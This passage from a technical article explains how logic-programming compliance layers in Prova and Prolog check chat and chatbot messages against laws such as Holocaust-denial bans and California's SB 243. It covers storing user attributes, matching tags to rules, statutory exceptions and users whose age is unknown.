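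How a system stores age also matters. The 2024 prototype stores an age rather than a date of birth, so the value goes out of date on the user's next birthday. A year of birth isn't precise enough, since a person born in 2012 could be 13 or 14 during 2026. ChatGPT's "under 18" category cannot settle Lena's case.

### Who else is present

In the 2024 prototype, the attribute `chat_context` describes the kind of chat, such as one that includes minors. The chat platform infers this from the ages of the people in the room, so one wrong age can change the verdict for everyone. If the system records the only child in a room as an adult, toxic messages get through, and if it records an adult as a child, it restricts the whole room.

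False restrictions become likely in large rooms. If the system again has a 5% chance of mistaking any one adult for a minor, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one mistake in a room of 20 adults is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. An error rate that seems tolerable for individual accounts could therefore put most large adult rooms under rules for children.

The value also changes as people come and go. A message posted a minute before a child arrives is not restricted, although it may still be on the screen. The public demonstration could not reveal much about these errors because each of its four chatrooms had a single virtual partner with a preset age and origin.

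A chatbot conversation usually has one human participant, which makes the context simpler. The operator knows what kind of service it runs, such as a homework helper or a companion. It may still be wrong about who is reading if a family shares a tablet, and in a group chat it has to consider every reader.

### Solid Pods and consent

Most of the age checks above leave the result with the operator. The 2024 prototype instead keeps personal data in a Solid Pod, an online data store that belongs to the user. Solid is a platform built on web standards that separates people's data from the applications that use them. Users can run a Pod themselves or choose a provider, and they decide which applications may read it. In the prototype, the process works as follows:

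1. The user creates a Solid account. The profile in the Pod holds a name, an age and a location of origin.
2. The user logs into the chat application through Solid, consents to its use of the data and joins a chatroom.
3. The application retrieves the attributes it needs. To protect children, it asks whether the user is a minor, given the person's age and country of origin.
4. When a message needs a compliance check, the application sends the author's attributes along with the language model's result.
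5. The application keeps the data only for the duration of the chat session. The permanent copy stays in the Pod.
6. When the user leaves the chatroom, the consent ends. If that user was the only minor, the room opens again to content for adults.

This arrangement gives people control over their data but doesn't ensure that the data is true. The owner of a Pod can enter a false age as easily as a newcomer on Discord can. A trusted body could digitally sign the age, so that the user could store it but not change it without invalidating the signature, but Fillies and colleagues don't describe doing this.

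Consent is also more complicated than the steps suggest. As designed, the chat excludes users who refuse. The fourteen-year-old German in the paper's example probably could not give valid consent alone. Under Article 8 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, people must generally be at least 16 to consent to an online service's use of their personal data. Countries may lower this age to 13, but Germany has not, so a parent would have to agree.

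To write counter-speech, the prototype sends the user's national origin and language to OpenAI's servers in a prompt for GPT-3.5. Even if the chat application discards its own copy at the end of the session, it cannot delete the data already sent.

### The price of a finer check

The system needs only a country to apply a rule about Greece, but it needs a state for the Californian rule and an exact age for the German definition of a child. For a rule about minors in a chatroom, it needs the ages of everyone there. Each added detail can prevent a wrong verdict, but it also requires the operator to learn more about its users, most of whom will never receive an unlawful message.

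Kroeber-Riel, Google's vice president for government affairs in Europe, argues that identity checks for everyone would threaten privacy and exclude people who have no documents. Google has a commercial interest in lighter requirements, but the objection is sound. Predicting age from behaviour avoids asking everyone for documents, but the provider has to analyse the activity of adults as well as children. If the system mistakes an adult for a minor, the adult has to provide a selfie or a document to correct the error.

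The 2025 prototype attaches a location to every message it checks. Fillies and colleagues write that the system doesn't explicitly save personal data, but they acknowledge that it lacks advanced measures to protect that data.

A logic program can slightly reduce the data an operator collects. Line 4 of the five-line program checks for a tag before it checks for a location. If a reply has no tags, the proof fails at the first condition and the program does not need the user's location. An operator could therefore leave the location in the Pod and request it only when a proof reaches the second condition. Reversing the conditions would give the same verdicts, but the program would look up a location for every reply.

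The program could also request less information. To apply the German definition, it needs only a yes or no from a trusted source on whether Lena is under 14. However, an operator that logs several such answers can combine them to narrow down a user's age. A user who is under 16 but not under 14, for example, must be 14 or 15. This method also does not reduce the data that behavioural age prediction requires, since that system must observe people before any rule uses their age.

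### When a model writes the message

A language model has no nationality or age, so an operator that reuses either prototype's check has to send the reader's details in place of the author's. If an American company entered its own location, the program would clear the Auschwitz reply for every reader in Greece. Using the data centre's location would be worse, because the verdict could change whenever the company moved its computing work.

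In a private chat, the person who writes the question also reads the answer, so the layer can use the same location and age to check both messages. But the legal question is different for each. If Anna posts a denial, she may have broken the law herself, whereas if a chatbot sends her one, the question is whether the company that operates it has failed in a duty. The French investigation after Grok's posts likewise concerns X and the people who run it.

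A rule for replies therefore needs to include the operator:

```
breach(O, M, U) :- runs(O, S), location(U, L),
                   duty(L, S, T), tag(M, T).
```

Operator O breaches a duty by sending message M to user U if O runs a service of kind S, U is in place L, M has tag T, and L forbids services of kind S to send material with that tag. A duty owed only to minors would also need the condition `minor(U)`. The facts that language models write for the 2025 prototype cannot specify the operator or the kind of service, so they could not express a duty that applies to companion chatbots but not to search engines.

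It is still unclear what age-check laws require of chatbots. Many US state laws apply to sites where at least a third of the content is pornographic, but Tech Policy Press points out that a chatbot has no fixed body of content to measure. The British regulator Ofcom has said that the Online Safety Act covers chatbots, but concedes that the details of compliance are unsettled. A compliance layer can at least work without content to inspect in advance, because it checks each reply after the model has written it.

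The company that made the model may also know nothing about the reader. If a business builds a tutoring app on Claude, the pupils are that business's customers. Anthropic's *Child safety guidance for developers* says such businesses control their product's design and user base and are best placed to deal with its particular risks. Anthropic lists age verification among the possible safeguards for organisations that serve minors. The business that deploys the chatbot would therefore naturally supply the attributes, and it has to run the compliance layer itself or pass its customers' details to someone who does.

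Replies also need an attribute for whether the message is public, which neither prototype supplies. Section 130(3) of Germany's Criminal Code bans Holocaust denial in public or at a meeting. Anyone on X could read Grok's reply, but the same words in a private chat with one user might not meet that condition. A rule that checks only the tag and the country could therefore report a crime where there was none.

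## How the rules match a message and return a verdict

Once the tags and attributes are available, the compliance layer has to send them to the rules and get a verdict back. The five-line program didn't need this step because it already contained its facts. In a running chat system, the tags change with every message, and the user often changes too.

Both prototypes use Prova, an open-source extension of Prolog, to handle this exchange. Prova's rules can react to incoming messages and call Java code.

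### The request and the three legal rules

In the 2024 prototype, the chat application sends the compliance check five values: `user_location`, `user_age`, `chat_context`, `hate_speech_score` and `hol`, the marker for Holocaust denial. The service turns each value into a slot, which is a pair of a name and a value. For the Greek user who denies the Holocaust, the slots could look like this (the age and the chat context are only examples):

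```
{user_location->greece, user_age->35, chat_context->adults,
 hate_speech_score->5, hol->hol_denial}
```

Slots correspond to a Java HashMap, a table that stores values by name (Schäfermeier, Mitsikas and Paschke, 2022, *Modeling a GDPR Compliant Data Wallet Application in Prova and AspectOWL*). Their order therefore doesn't matter. Without slots, order matters, so `location(usa, ben)` means something different from `location(ben, usa)`.

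The legal check consists of three rules. This is how Fillies and colleagues wrote them, with line numbers added:

```
 1  legalChecker() :-
 2      rcvMult(X, P, F, executionRequest,
 3              {hol->hol_denial, user_location->L})
 4              [illCountry(L)],
 5      spawn(X, $Service, result,
 6            ["legal_violation", "Holocaust Denial"]),
 7      spawn(X, $Service, resume, []).
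```

 8  legalChecker() :-
 9      rcvMult(X, P, F, executionRequest,
10              {hol->hol_denial, user_location->L})
11              [not(illCountry(L))],
12      spawn(X, $Service, resume, []).

13  legalChecker() :-
14      rcvMult(X, P, F, executionRequest, {hol->H})
15              [not_equal(H, hol_denial)],
16      spawn(X, $Service, resume, []).
```

Line 1 names the rule. It has no arguments because everything it needs comes from the message. `rcvMult` in line 2 makes the rule wait for messages. Its five arguments are an identifier for the conversation, the protocol that carries the message, the sender, the type of message and the content. The first three are variables, so they match any value, but the type must be `executionRequest`.

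Line 3 is a pattern that the content must fit. The value of `hol` has to be `hol_denial`, while the variable `L` takes whatever location the request contains. The pattern omits age, chat context and severity, so these can have any value.

Line 4 is a guard condition, which Prova marks with square brackets. `illCountry(L)` is true if the rulebase has a fact that Holocaust denial is illegal in `L`. Prova tests a guard after the message matches the pattern but before the rule accepts the message. A rule cannot release a message after accepting it, so if `illCountry(L)` were an ordinary condition after the comma, the rule would accept the Californian's message, fail on the country and never reach line 7.

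Lines 5 and 6 write the verdict. `spawn` calls a Java method, in this case `result`, which adds the kind of violation and the reason to the answer. Line 7 calls `resume`, which wakes the part of the Java service that is waiting to reply to the chat application.

The rule in lines 8 to 12 handles a denial in a place that doesn't ban it, and the rule in lines 13 to 16 handles a message that is not a denial. Neither rule writes anything to the answer; they only wake the Java service so that it doesn't keep waiting when there is nothing to report.

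The `not` in line 11 is negation as failure. Prova programmers can define it themselves in two lines:

```
not(A) :- derive(A), !, fail().
not(_).
```

Prova first tries to prove `A` with `derive(A)`. If it succeeds, the exclamation mark (a cut) stops Prova from trying the second line, and `fail()` makes the negation false. If Prova cannot prove `A`, it goes to the second line, which is true for anything. The order is essential because if the two lines were swapped, every negation would succeed, and line 11 would accept denials from Greece as well.

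Guards can also test where a rule came from. In *Rules and Logic Programming for the Web*, Paschke (2011) gives an example in which each rule carries its author's name and a guard admits only rules by trusted authors. An operator could use this to apply only legal rules that a lawyer has approved. The published code of the two prototypes has no such test, even though language models write the legal facts in the 2025 system.

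### Two users deny the Holocaust

Fillies and colleagues describe the list of countries behind `illCountry` but do not print it. Suppose that it contains `illCountry(greece)` and has no entry for the United States. The Greek user's request then goes through the legal check as follows:

1. The request fits the patterns in lines 3 and 10, with `greece` as the value of `L`. It also fits line 14, with `hol_denial` as the value of `H`.
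2. Prova tests the guards. `illCountry(greece)` is a fact, so the guard in line 4 succeeds and the one in line 11 fails. The guard in line 15 fails because `H` is equal to `hol_denial`.
3. Only the rule in lines 1 to 7 accepts the request. It adds a legal violation to the answer and wakes the Java service.
4. The service then runs the ethical check. Its rules are similar but ignore the location, so they add an ethical violation and the severity score.

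The chat application receives the result as JSON:

```
{"response": {
    "legal_violation":   {"reason": "Holocaust Denial"},
    "ethical_violation": {"reason": "Holocaust Denial", "score": 5}}}
```

For the Californian, `L` is `usa`. Prova cannot prove `illCountry(usa)`, so the guard in line 4 fails and the guard in line 11 succeeds. The rule in lines 8 to 12 accepts the request and wakes the Java service without writing anything. The ethical check adds the same entry as before, so the answer contains an ethical violation but no legal one.

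The guards in lines 4 and 11 are exact opposites, and line 15 covers everything that is not a denial. So if both slots are present, exactly one rule accepts each request. A reader can confirm this by reading 16 lines of code, without testing the program on thousands of messages.

### A rule for age and chat context

The three rules do not use `user_age` or `chat_context`, which Fillies and colleagues included for later extensions. The rule below illustrates such an extension and does not come from the prototype. In a private conversation with a chatbot, it stops any reply with a severity above 2 if the reader is under 18.

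```
ethicalChecker() :-
    rcvMult(X, P, F, executionRequest,
            {user_age->A, chat_context->private,
             hate_speech_score->S})
            [A < 18, S > 2],
    spawn(X, $Service, result,
          ["ethical_violation", "Unsuitable for a minor"]),
    spawn(X, $Service, resume, []).
```

Suppose the chatbot drafts a reply with a severity of 3 for Lena, who is 14. The request fits the pattern, with `A` set to 14 and `S` set to 3. Both comparisons in the guard are true, so the rule accepts the request and reports a violation. If the reader is 40, the first comparison is false and the rule does nothing.

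If Lena reads the same reply in a group chat, the value of `chat_context` might be `minors_present`. That value does not unify with `private`, so the rule does not apply and Lena is not protected. The operator would need a second rule for group chats, which could omit the reader's age because one child in the chat is enough to trigger it.

The rule also depends on the Java code around it. An HTTP request carries its parameters as text, so the service has to convert "14" to a number before Prova can compare it with 18.

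When two rules accept the same request, the answer may lack one of the reasons. If the reply to Lena also denies the Holocaust, both this rule and the existing ethical rule will report a violation. Each rule calls `resume`, and the first call may wake the Java service before the other rule has written its result.

*LLM Logic Guardrails*, a book chapter from Leanpub, includes a Prolog program that checks investment advice from a language model. One of its rules limits clients over 65 to 30% in stocks and cryptocurrency. The program uses the Prolog command `findall` to try every rule and collect all the violations in a list before it returns anything. Given an unsuitable portfolio for a 72-year-old, it returns four errors. If the list is empty, the advice may go to the client.

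### Six arguments for any law

The 2024 rules mention Holocaust denial by name, so each new offence would need its own rules. The 2025 prototype instead has a few general rules and stores each law as a fact with the predicate `isIllegal`. The fact has six arguments, shown here for two of the examples that Fillies and colleagues give:

| Argument | Simple fact | Combined fact |
|---|---|---|
| Category | `sexual_or_obscene` | `hate_speech` |
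| Label | `sexual_harassment` | `extremist_symbols` |
| Second category | `_` | `violence_or_threats` |
| Second label | `_` | `symbolic_threat` |
| Region | `usa` | `california` |
| Legal basis | 18 U.S.C. § 2244A | California Penal Code § 11411 |

The underscore is an unnamed variable that unifies with anything. The simple fact therefore classifies sexual harassment as illegal in the United States, whatever other labels the message has. The combined fact applies only if a message has both labels.

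The Java service sends the legal check one category at a time, with a list of the labels in that category and the user's region. The following rule then looks for simple facts:

```
1  illegalOrCombination(X, Cat1, ListSubCat1, Region, Law) :-
2      element(SubCat1, ListSubCat1),
3      isIllegal(Cat1, SubCat1, Cat2, SubCat2, Region, Law),
4      free(Cat2),
5      spawn(X, $Service, updateResponse,
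6            [X, "legal_violation", Cat1, SubCat1, Law, Region]).
```

Suppose a message from the United States has the label `sexual_harassment`. Line 2 takes this label from the list. Line 3 finds the simple fact in the table, and `Law` takes the citation as its value. `Cat2` unifies with the underscore and so still has no value. Line 4 tests for this, because a variable without a value means the fact has no second condition. The last two lines write the violation and its citation to the answer, which the chat system can show to the user.

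A companion rule has `bound(Cat2)` in line 4, which succeeds only if `Cat2` has a value, so the rule finds combined facts. It notifies the Java service that the message needs a further check for combinations, but doesn't report a violation because the other label might be missing.

The underscores save a lot of writing, but a fact with too many of them matches messages it shouldn't. If someone replaced the second category and label in the Californian fact with underscores, the ban on threats with extremist symbols would become a ban on the symbols themselves. A history teacher's message about the swastika could then count as a crime. Prova would load the altered fact without an error because it would still be valid code.

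### Extremist symbols and threats in California

Suppose a message from California has the labels `extremist_symbols` and `symbolic_threat`. The service first sends the category `hate_speech` with the label `extremist_symbols`. The legal check finds the combined fact and requests the further check. The service also sends `violence_or_threats` with `symbolic_threat`, but no fact in the table begins with these two values, so this search finds nothing.

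In the further check, the service sends both categories together, and a different rule receives them. Its central lines are:

```
1  rcvMult(X, P, F, complianceRequest,
2          [Cat1, ListSubCat1, Cat2, ListSubCat2, Region]),
3  element(SubCat1, ListSubCat1),
4  isIllegal(Cat1, SubCat1, Cat2Ground, SubCatGround, Region, Law),
5  bound(Cat2Ground),
6  equal(CatGround, Cat2),
```

Line 4 finds the Californian fact again and gives `Cat2Ground` the value `violence_or_threats`. The rule should then compare this value with the second category in the message. If they match, and the second label matches too, the rule reports one violation for each of the two labels. The answer therefore lists the same section of the Penal Code twice, although the user has committed only one offence.

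The comparison in line 6 uses `CatGround`, apparently a misprint for `Cat2Ground`, the variable in lines 4 and 5. Prova treats these as unrelated variables. `CatGround` has no value yet, so it can take the value of any category, and the test should always succeed. The paper leaves out the lines that follow. If one of them compares the labels, the misprint is harmless, because none of the 54 labels belongs to two categories. Otherwise, any message with an extremist symbol and a label from another category could count as an illegal threat in California.

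The order of the two categories also matters. If the service sent `violence_or_threats` first, line 4 would find no fact that begins with `violence_or_threats` followed by `symbolic_threat`. So the service has to try each pair in both orders, or the rulebase has to contain each combined fact twice, once in each order.

### Why pairs are expensive

The number of pairs grows much faster than the number of tags. Each of a message's n tags can pair with n − 1 others, but this counts every pair twice, so the message has n(n − 1)/2 pairs. The message in which an adult blackmails a young person has six tags and so 15 pairs. Ten tags give 45 pairs, or 90 if the order matters. A message with all 54 labels would have 1,431 pairs.

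Fillies and colleagues describe checking all pairs as computationally intensive, though they give no timings. The prototype therefore first looks for a combined fact that could apply. Most messages match none, so the service forms no pairs for them.

A law may also have more than two conditions, but the six arguments can't hold a third. With two more arguments for a third label, the same method would have to test 120 combinations for ten tags. The format also can't express a condition such as the reader's age, because every condition must be a label from the list.

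The cost comes from the way the prototype searches, and a logic program can avoid it. Suppose that the tags of a message are facts, as in the five-line program, but with the category added. A single rule, again an illustration and not part of the prototype, can then find both simple and combined violations:

```
unlawful(M, U, Law) :-
    location(U, R),
    isIllegal(C1, T1, C2, T2, R, Law),
    tag(M, C1, T1),
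    tag(M, C2, T2).
```

This rule starts from the laws of the user's region and looks for the tags that each law requires. For the Californian fact, it looks for `extremist_symbols` and then for `symbolic_threat`, whatever order the message lists them in. If a message has ten tags, the rule never forms the other 44 of the 45 possible pairs. The same rule also handles simple facts, because their second category and label are variables, so the last condition succeeds with any tag, including the one already found.

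The service has to add the facts about each message and remove them afterwards, without mixing up users whose messages arrive at the same time. Mitsikas, Schäfermeier and colleagues (2024) built a system that does this, described in *Distributed Component Interoperation and Execution for Norm-Based Real-time Compliance*. It plans how to move personal data between servers and has a legal checker and an ethical checker, both written in Prolog-based languages. Each query contains a question and the relevant facts. The checker adds the facts temporarily, works out the answer and then discards them. Other queries running at the same time cannot access those facts.

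The team also measured how much time communication adds. On a laptop, six test scenarios took 0.85 seconds in total when all the parts ran as one program, 1.50 seconds when the checkers were separate services, and 6.44 seconds when those services also translated each query into RuleML, an exchange format for rules. In the slowest version, sending and converting messages therefore took more time than the reasoning. The 2025 chat prototype passes its messages between Java and Prova within one service, which should be faster, but sending 45 separate messages to ask one question is still slow.

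### Where matching breaks

A logic program usually gives no error when two names fail to match. It finds no proof, so a program that searches for violations returns the same result as it would for a lawful message.

The simplest kind of wrong name is a misspelt tag, such as `reputational_threat` for `reputational_threats`. The 2024 rules handle a wrong name differently. They use the value `hol_denial`, whereas the 2025 tagger uses the label `holocaust_denial`. If a developer connected the newer tagger to the older rules without converting the label, the comparison on line 15 would treat the two names as different. The rule for harmless messages would then accept every denial, and the legal check would clear them all, even in Greece.

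A capital letter can cause the opposite error by turning the country into a variable, so `illCountry(Greece)` means that Holocaust denial is illegal everywhere. A Californian who posted a denial would then get a warning about a law that California does not have.

Quoted text is another common source of errors. In many versions of Prolog, `"low"` and `low` are different kinds of value and do not unify. According to a comment in the Leanpub code, the program may read a JSON value as either kind, depending on the settings. If it reads the value as the wrong kind, the rules for cautious investors never apply. Prova treats Java strings as ordinary constants, as Paschke explains, so this mistake should be less likely there.

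A developer can catch most wrong names by comparing every constant in the rulebase with the fixed list of labels and regions before the system starts. A syntax check is not enough, because a wrong name such as `reputational_threat` is still valid Prolog.

#### A missing slot

A request may also lack a slot altogether, for instance because the user's profile has no location. It is unclear how the 2024 rules would handle a denial in this case. In an example by Schäfermeier and colleagues, one program sends a message with three slots to a rule whose pattern has four. If the example works as printed, Prova accepts the message and leaves the variable for the missing slot without a value.

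The guard in line 4 would then check whether denial is illegal in any country. It would match Greece and report a legal violation, even if the user was in California. The five-line program has the opposite problem and clears a reply when the location is missing.

If Prova instead rejects a message that lacks a slot, the request fits neither line 3 nor line 10. It still fits line 14, but the guard in line 15 rejects it because the message is a denial. No rule accepts the request, so none wakes the Java service.

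#### A request that no rule accepts

Fillies and colleagues say the call to `resume` improves performance, which suggests that the service would eventually stop waiting even without it. The service would then probably report no legal violation. The chat application could not distinguish this answer from one reached by applying a rule to the message and finding it lawful.

This situation is common in the 2025 prototype because its printed rules wake the Java service only after they find a matching fact. If a message has only the tag `off_topic` and no law of the region mentions that tag, the search fails and the rule never reaches `resume`. The 2024 prototype has a rule for harmless messages, but the printed 2025 rules do not. The Java code may handle such messages separately, but a reader cannot confirm this from the rules.

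#### California and the United States

Regions have to match exactly too. In the 2025 paper by Fillies and colleagues, the blackmail message comes with the location `california`, and one of its tags is `sexual_harassment`. The paper's example of a fact against sexual harassment has the region `usa`. Although California is part of the United States, Prova treats `california` and `usa` as different constants. A search for `isIllegal` with the region `california` does not find the federal fact, so that fact would not stop the message.

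The same thing can happen with any federal law, because none of the printed rules relates a state to its country. The service could add the second region when it processes a message before sending it to Prova, but the paper doesn't mention this. The 2024 prototype has a similar weakness. If a profile gave the Greek user's location as `delphi`, Prova could not prove `illCountry(delphi)` and would clear the denial.

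A few more lines would repair the gap:

```
part_of(california, usa).
applies(R, R).
applies(R, S) :- part_of(R, S).
```

The second line means that a region's own laws apply there, and the third means that the laws of the larger region apply too. The legal check would then search for facts from any region `S` for which it can prove `applies(california, S)`, so it would find both Californian and federal laws. Each state needs its own `part_of` fact. If someone forgets one, the check would skip federal law for that state without any warning.

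#### Asking the question the other way round

The effect of a failed match depends on what the program is trying to prove. The Prova prototypes search for a violation, so a failed match usually lets the message through. The planning system by Mitsikas and colleagues uses its legal checker to look for a proof that a plan is legal. If the checker finds no proof, it returns an empty list and the system rejects the plan. A misspelt name there would block a lawful data transfer, which somebody would probably notice.

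A chatbot cannot copy this approach directly, because nobody can list everything that a reply may lawfully contain. But the compliance layer can require proof that a reply was checked. In the 2024 prototype, for example, the rules for lawful messages could add the word "checked" to the answer before they call `resume`. The chat application would then send a reply only if the answer contained this word and no violation. A request that no rule accepted would stay blocked, and a developer could use its log entry to find the missing value. This change would not catch a wrong name such as `holocaust_denial` in the 2024 rules, because a rule accepts that request and would mark it as checked.

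## Exceptions, overlapping jurisdictions and unknown values

The printed rules of the two Prova prototypes contain bans but no exceptions. Statutes usually have both, and an exception often comes well after the rule it limits. *Catala* uses an American tax provision as its running example. One paragraph exempts the profit from selling a home, the next caps the exemption at $250,000, and another raises the cap to $500,000 for some married couples. A programmer who stopped after the first paragraph would wrongly exempt profit above the cap.

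Chatbot laws have the same structure. California's Senate Bill 1119, known as Adam's Law, became law on 10 September 2026. Its text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), requires operators to take reasonable measures to stop a companion chatbot from trying to diagnose or treat a child's health problems. Chatbots that are designed for this and regulated as medical devices under federal law are exempt.

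### One exception written three ways

With negation as failure, the exception becomes one more condition of the rule:

```
health_ban(M, U) :- child(U), tag(M, diagnosis),
                    from(M, S), not(medical_device(S)).
```

Message M breaks the health ban for user U if U is a child, M contains a diagnosis, and the program cannot prove that the chatbot S is a medical device. The rule concludes `health_ban` rather than a general "block" because the exception for medical devices lifts only this ban. If a medical device sends a message that contains a diagnosis and also denies the Holocaust, the message should still be blocked for the denial.

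This form is short and runs in Prova unchanged, but it is awkward to amend. Adam's Law lists fourteen kinds of reply that operators must try to prevent. A further exception to all fourteen allows a chatbot to give a child age-appropriate information about abuse, neglect or bullying. Unless the programmer planned for a shared exception, someone has to add the same negation to fourteen rules, and they will get no warning if they miss one. An exception to an exception needs a negation inside a negation, the construction that went wrong for the abandoned infant in the British Nationality Act program.

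With explicit priorities, the exception is a separate rule that outranks the ban:

```
r1: health_ban(M, U)    <= child(U), tag(M, diagnosis).
r2: no_health_ban(M, U) <= from(M, S), medical_device(S).
r2 > r1.
```

The sign `<=` means "normally implies", and the last line means that r2 takes precedence if both rules apply. Adding an exception requires a new rule and a new priority, but no change to r1. However, a reader must find every rule that outranks r1 to know what r1 does. If a programmer adds an exception but forgets its priority, many systems of this kind draw no conclusion when the two rules conflict. Prova would need an additional program to interpret the priorities.

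PROLEG, a language for legal reasoning based on Prolog, attaches the exception to the conclusion it defeats:

```
health_ban(M, U) <= child(U), tag(M, diagnosis).
exception(health_ban(M, U), device_reply(M)).
device_reply(M) <= from(M, S), medical_device(S).
```

Satoh, in *PROLEG*, translates a rule with conditions C₁ to Cₙ and exceptions E₁ and E₂ into a Prolog rule with the conditions C₁, …, Cₙ, not E₁, not E₂. PROLEG can therefore express exactly what Prolog with negation as failure can. Its advantage is that amending the statute means adding or deleting a line, and the general rule stays readable.

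Exceptions can have exceptions. In Satoh's example, Alice buys real estate from Bob and later rescinds the contract on the ground that she is a minor. But Bob had threatened her into rescinding so that he could sell to someone else at a higher price. The contract gives Alice a right to the property, the rescission defeats that right, and the threat defeats the rescission, so Alice can still demand the property. Satoh's rulebase has about 2,500 rules, mainly on Japanese contract law. Law graduates checked it against multiple-choice questions from the bar exams of 2009 to 2022.

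Catala builds exceptions into the definition of each value. This is a form of default logic, in which a conclusion holds unless something defeats it. A definition has the form ⟨e₁, …, eₙ | condition :- result⟩, where e₁ to eₙ are the exceptions. For the health ban, it would be:

```
⟨ ⟨medical_device :- false⟩ | child and diagnosis :- true ⟩
```

The program evaluates the exceptions first. If exactly one applies, the program returns its value, so the ban is false for a medical device. If none applies and the condition is true, the program returns the result, which here is that the ban holds. If none applies and the condition is false, the definition has no value, and Catala falls back on false for yes-or-no questions.

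A Catala program stops with an error if two exceptions apply at once. Under the published definition, this happens even when both give the same answer. A medical chatbot that told a child about the signs of abuse could trigger this error, although both exceptions would permit the reply. To prevent it, the programmer has to rank or merge the exceptions. The error is a nuisance in a live chat, where the layer would have to hold the reply, but it is useful in testing because it exposes a conflict that Prolog would not report.

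For a Prova system, the PROLEG form is probably the best compromise. Lawyers can review rules and exceptions separately, and a small program can translate them into negation as failure before the service starts. Catala is better suited to laws that amount to calculations, such as tax and family benefits, than to rules that depend on how a tagger labels a sentence.

### A user of unknown age

All three forms need to know whether the user is a child. Suppose an operator wants to keep some replies from minors. A programmer could write either of these rules:

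```
block(M, U) :- adult_only(M), minor(U).         % block if minor
block(M, U) :- adult_only(M), not(adult(U)).    % block unless adult
```

With `minor` and `adult` defined by an age below 18 or of at least 18, the results for an adult-only reply are:

| User's age | Block if minor | Block unless adult |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | blocked | blocked |
| 40 | sent | sent |
| unknown | sent | blocked |

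The rules give the same result whenever the age is known, so a developer who tests them only on complete profiles will find no difference. Under negation as failure, `not(adult(U))` succeeds both for a proven minor and for a user whose age is missing, so the code doesn't make explicit the choice of how to treat unknown ages.

Courts face the same problem when the evidence does not settle a fact, and they still have to decide. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) explains that rules on the burden of proof determine which party bears the consequences of an unproven fact. Two cases in *Burden of Persuasion in Argumentation* (2020) show that uncertainty can lead to opposite outcomes under these rules. In one, a doctor is liable for harm unless she shows that she was not negligent. It remains uncertain whether she followed the guidelines, so she loses. In the other, a woman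 intentionally shot a robber, and the court must acquit her because it remains uncertain whether she acted in self-defence.

Negation as failure gives the right result for the doctor but the wrong one for the woman. Both rules have the form "liable (or guilty) unless E", and the program cannot prove E in either case, so it returns a result against the defendant in both. To acquit the woman, the programmer would have to replace `not(self_defence)` with a positive condition that the prosecution has disproved self-defence. Just as the word "unless" doesn't settle who must prove E, the grammar of a statute may not settle who should lose if a user's age stays unknown.

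#### A verdict of "cannot tell"

The program can also return the uncertainty instead of settling it in silence:

```
age_status(U, child)   :- age(U, A), A < 18.
age_status(U, adult)   :- age(U, A), A >= 18.
age_status(U, unknown) :- not(age(U, _)).

verdict(M, U, send)        :- not(adult_only(M)).
verdict(M, U, send)        :- adult_only(M), age_status(U, adult).
verdict(M, U, block)       :- adult_only(M), age_status(U, child).
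verdict(M, U, cannot_tell) :- adult_only(M), age_status(U, unknown).
```

The third line still uses negation as failure, but safely. It checks whether the rulebase contains any age for this user, and the rulebase is complete on that question. The underscore stays without a value on purpose, because any age would do.

A harmless reply goes out even if the age is unknown, since the age could not change the verdict. This follows Stephen Kleene's three-valued logic. If false counts as 0, unknown as ½ and true as 1, then "A and B" has the smaller of A's and B's values, so "false and unknown" is false and "true and unknown" is unknown. Because the ½ is not a probability, two unknown conditions joined by "and" remain unknown, whereas PL-Guard would multiply two probabilities of 0.5 and get 0.25.

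The operator also needs a rule for contradictory information. If a user claims to be 19 and the app store reports that the user is under 18, a rulebase that stores both would return both "send" and "block". The operator has to rank the sources or treat the disagreement as another case of "cannot tell".

When the third verdict results from an unknown age, the chat application can ask the chatbot for a version suitable for a child, send that at once, and invite the user to verify their age. Passing the case to a human reviewer would rarely help, since the reviewer cannot see the user's age either.

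A reviewer is more useful when the law is unclear. Yadamsuren, Platt and Diaz (2025), in *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency*, examined the tax provision on home sales, where the words "whichever is applicable" leave unclear which cap applies to some couples. They wrote both readings in Prolog, and the program reported the cases in which the results differed. Catala would have made the programmer choose a reading in advance. According to *Programming Languages and Law* (2022), s(LAW), another legal language, returns several answers depending on how someone resolves the ambiguity. A compliance layer could send replies that are lawful under both readings and escalate those that are lawful under only one to a reviewer.

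### Senate Bill 243 as rules

California's Senate Bill 243, the companion chatbot law from 2025, has several duties that apply only to a user "that the operator knows is a minor". The full text is in LegiScan's *Companion chatbots* (2025). The operator must tell such a user that they are talking to an AI, remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexual content. As a rule, the ban on telling a minor to engage in sexually explicit conduct could look like this:

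```
sb243_ban(O, M, U) :- runs(O, S), companion(S), from(M, S),
                      location(U, california), knows_minor(O, U),
                      tag(M, urges_sexual_conduct).
```

The predicate `companion(S)`, which is true when service S is a companion chatbot, needs its own rule with exceptions, because the law excludes customer service bots, some voice assistants and some video game characters. A game character is excluded only if its replies are limited to the game and it cannot discuss subjects such as mental health or self-harm.

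The result should make the layer block the reply, but it does not prove that the operator broke the law. The operator's duty is to take reasonable measures, and a compliance layer is one. If one bad reply gets past a well-designed layer, the operator may still have complied.

#### What counts as knowing

The condition is `knows_minor(O, U)` and not `minor(U)`. A fourteen-year-old who claims to be 30 is a minor, but the operator may not know it. The law does not define "knows", so any rule for it is an interpretation. A cautious version could be:

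```
knows_minor(O, U) :- stated_age(O, U, A), A < 18.
knows_minor(O, U) :- age_signal(O, U, under_18).
```

The second line is based on the Digital Age Assurance Act, another California law, under which app developers request an age signal from an operating system or app store. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, a developer that receives the signal counts as having actual knowledge of the user's age range, even if it deliberately ignores the signal.

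SB 243 does not settle whether an operator knows that a user is a minor if an age prediction model estimates a 70% chance of it. The same question arises if the fourteen-year-old who claimed to be 30 mentions being in eighth grade, and the tagger records the remark but no employee ever reads it.

A bill to change the standard stalled when it went to the inactive file on 30 August 2026, according to GovBuddy's *SB 300* (2026). The official summary of the bill's January version referred to "constructive knowledge" (roughly, what an operator should have known), but the section itself required "actual knowledge". A programmer working from the summary would have written a different rule from one working from the section.

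Under SB 243, a user of unknown age does not trigger the duties for minors. The law follows the pattern "block if minor", and these duties apply only if the operator knows the user is a minor.

#### Duties that depend on time and earlier messages

The three-hour reminder needs a clock:

```
reminder_due(O, U, Now) :- knows_minor(O, U),
                           last_reminder(U, T), Now - T >= 180.
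```

Times are in minutes. When the chat begins, there has been no reminder, so the service must store the starting time as the first `last_reminder`. Otherwise the second condition always fails and the program never requires a reminder.

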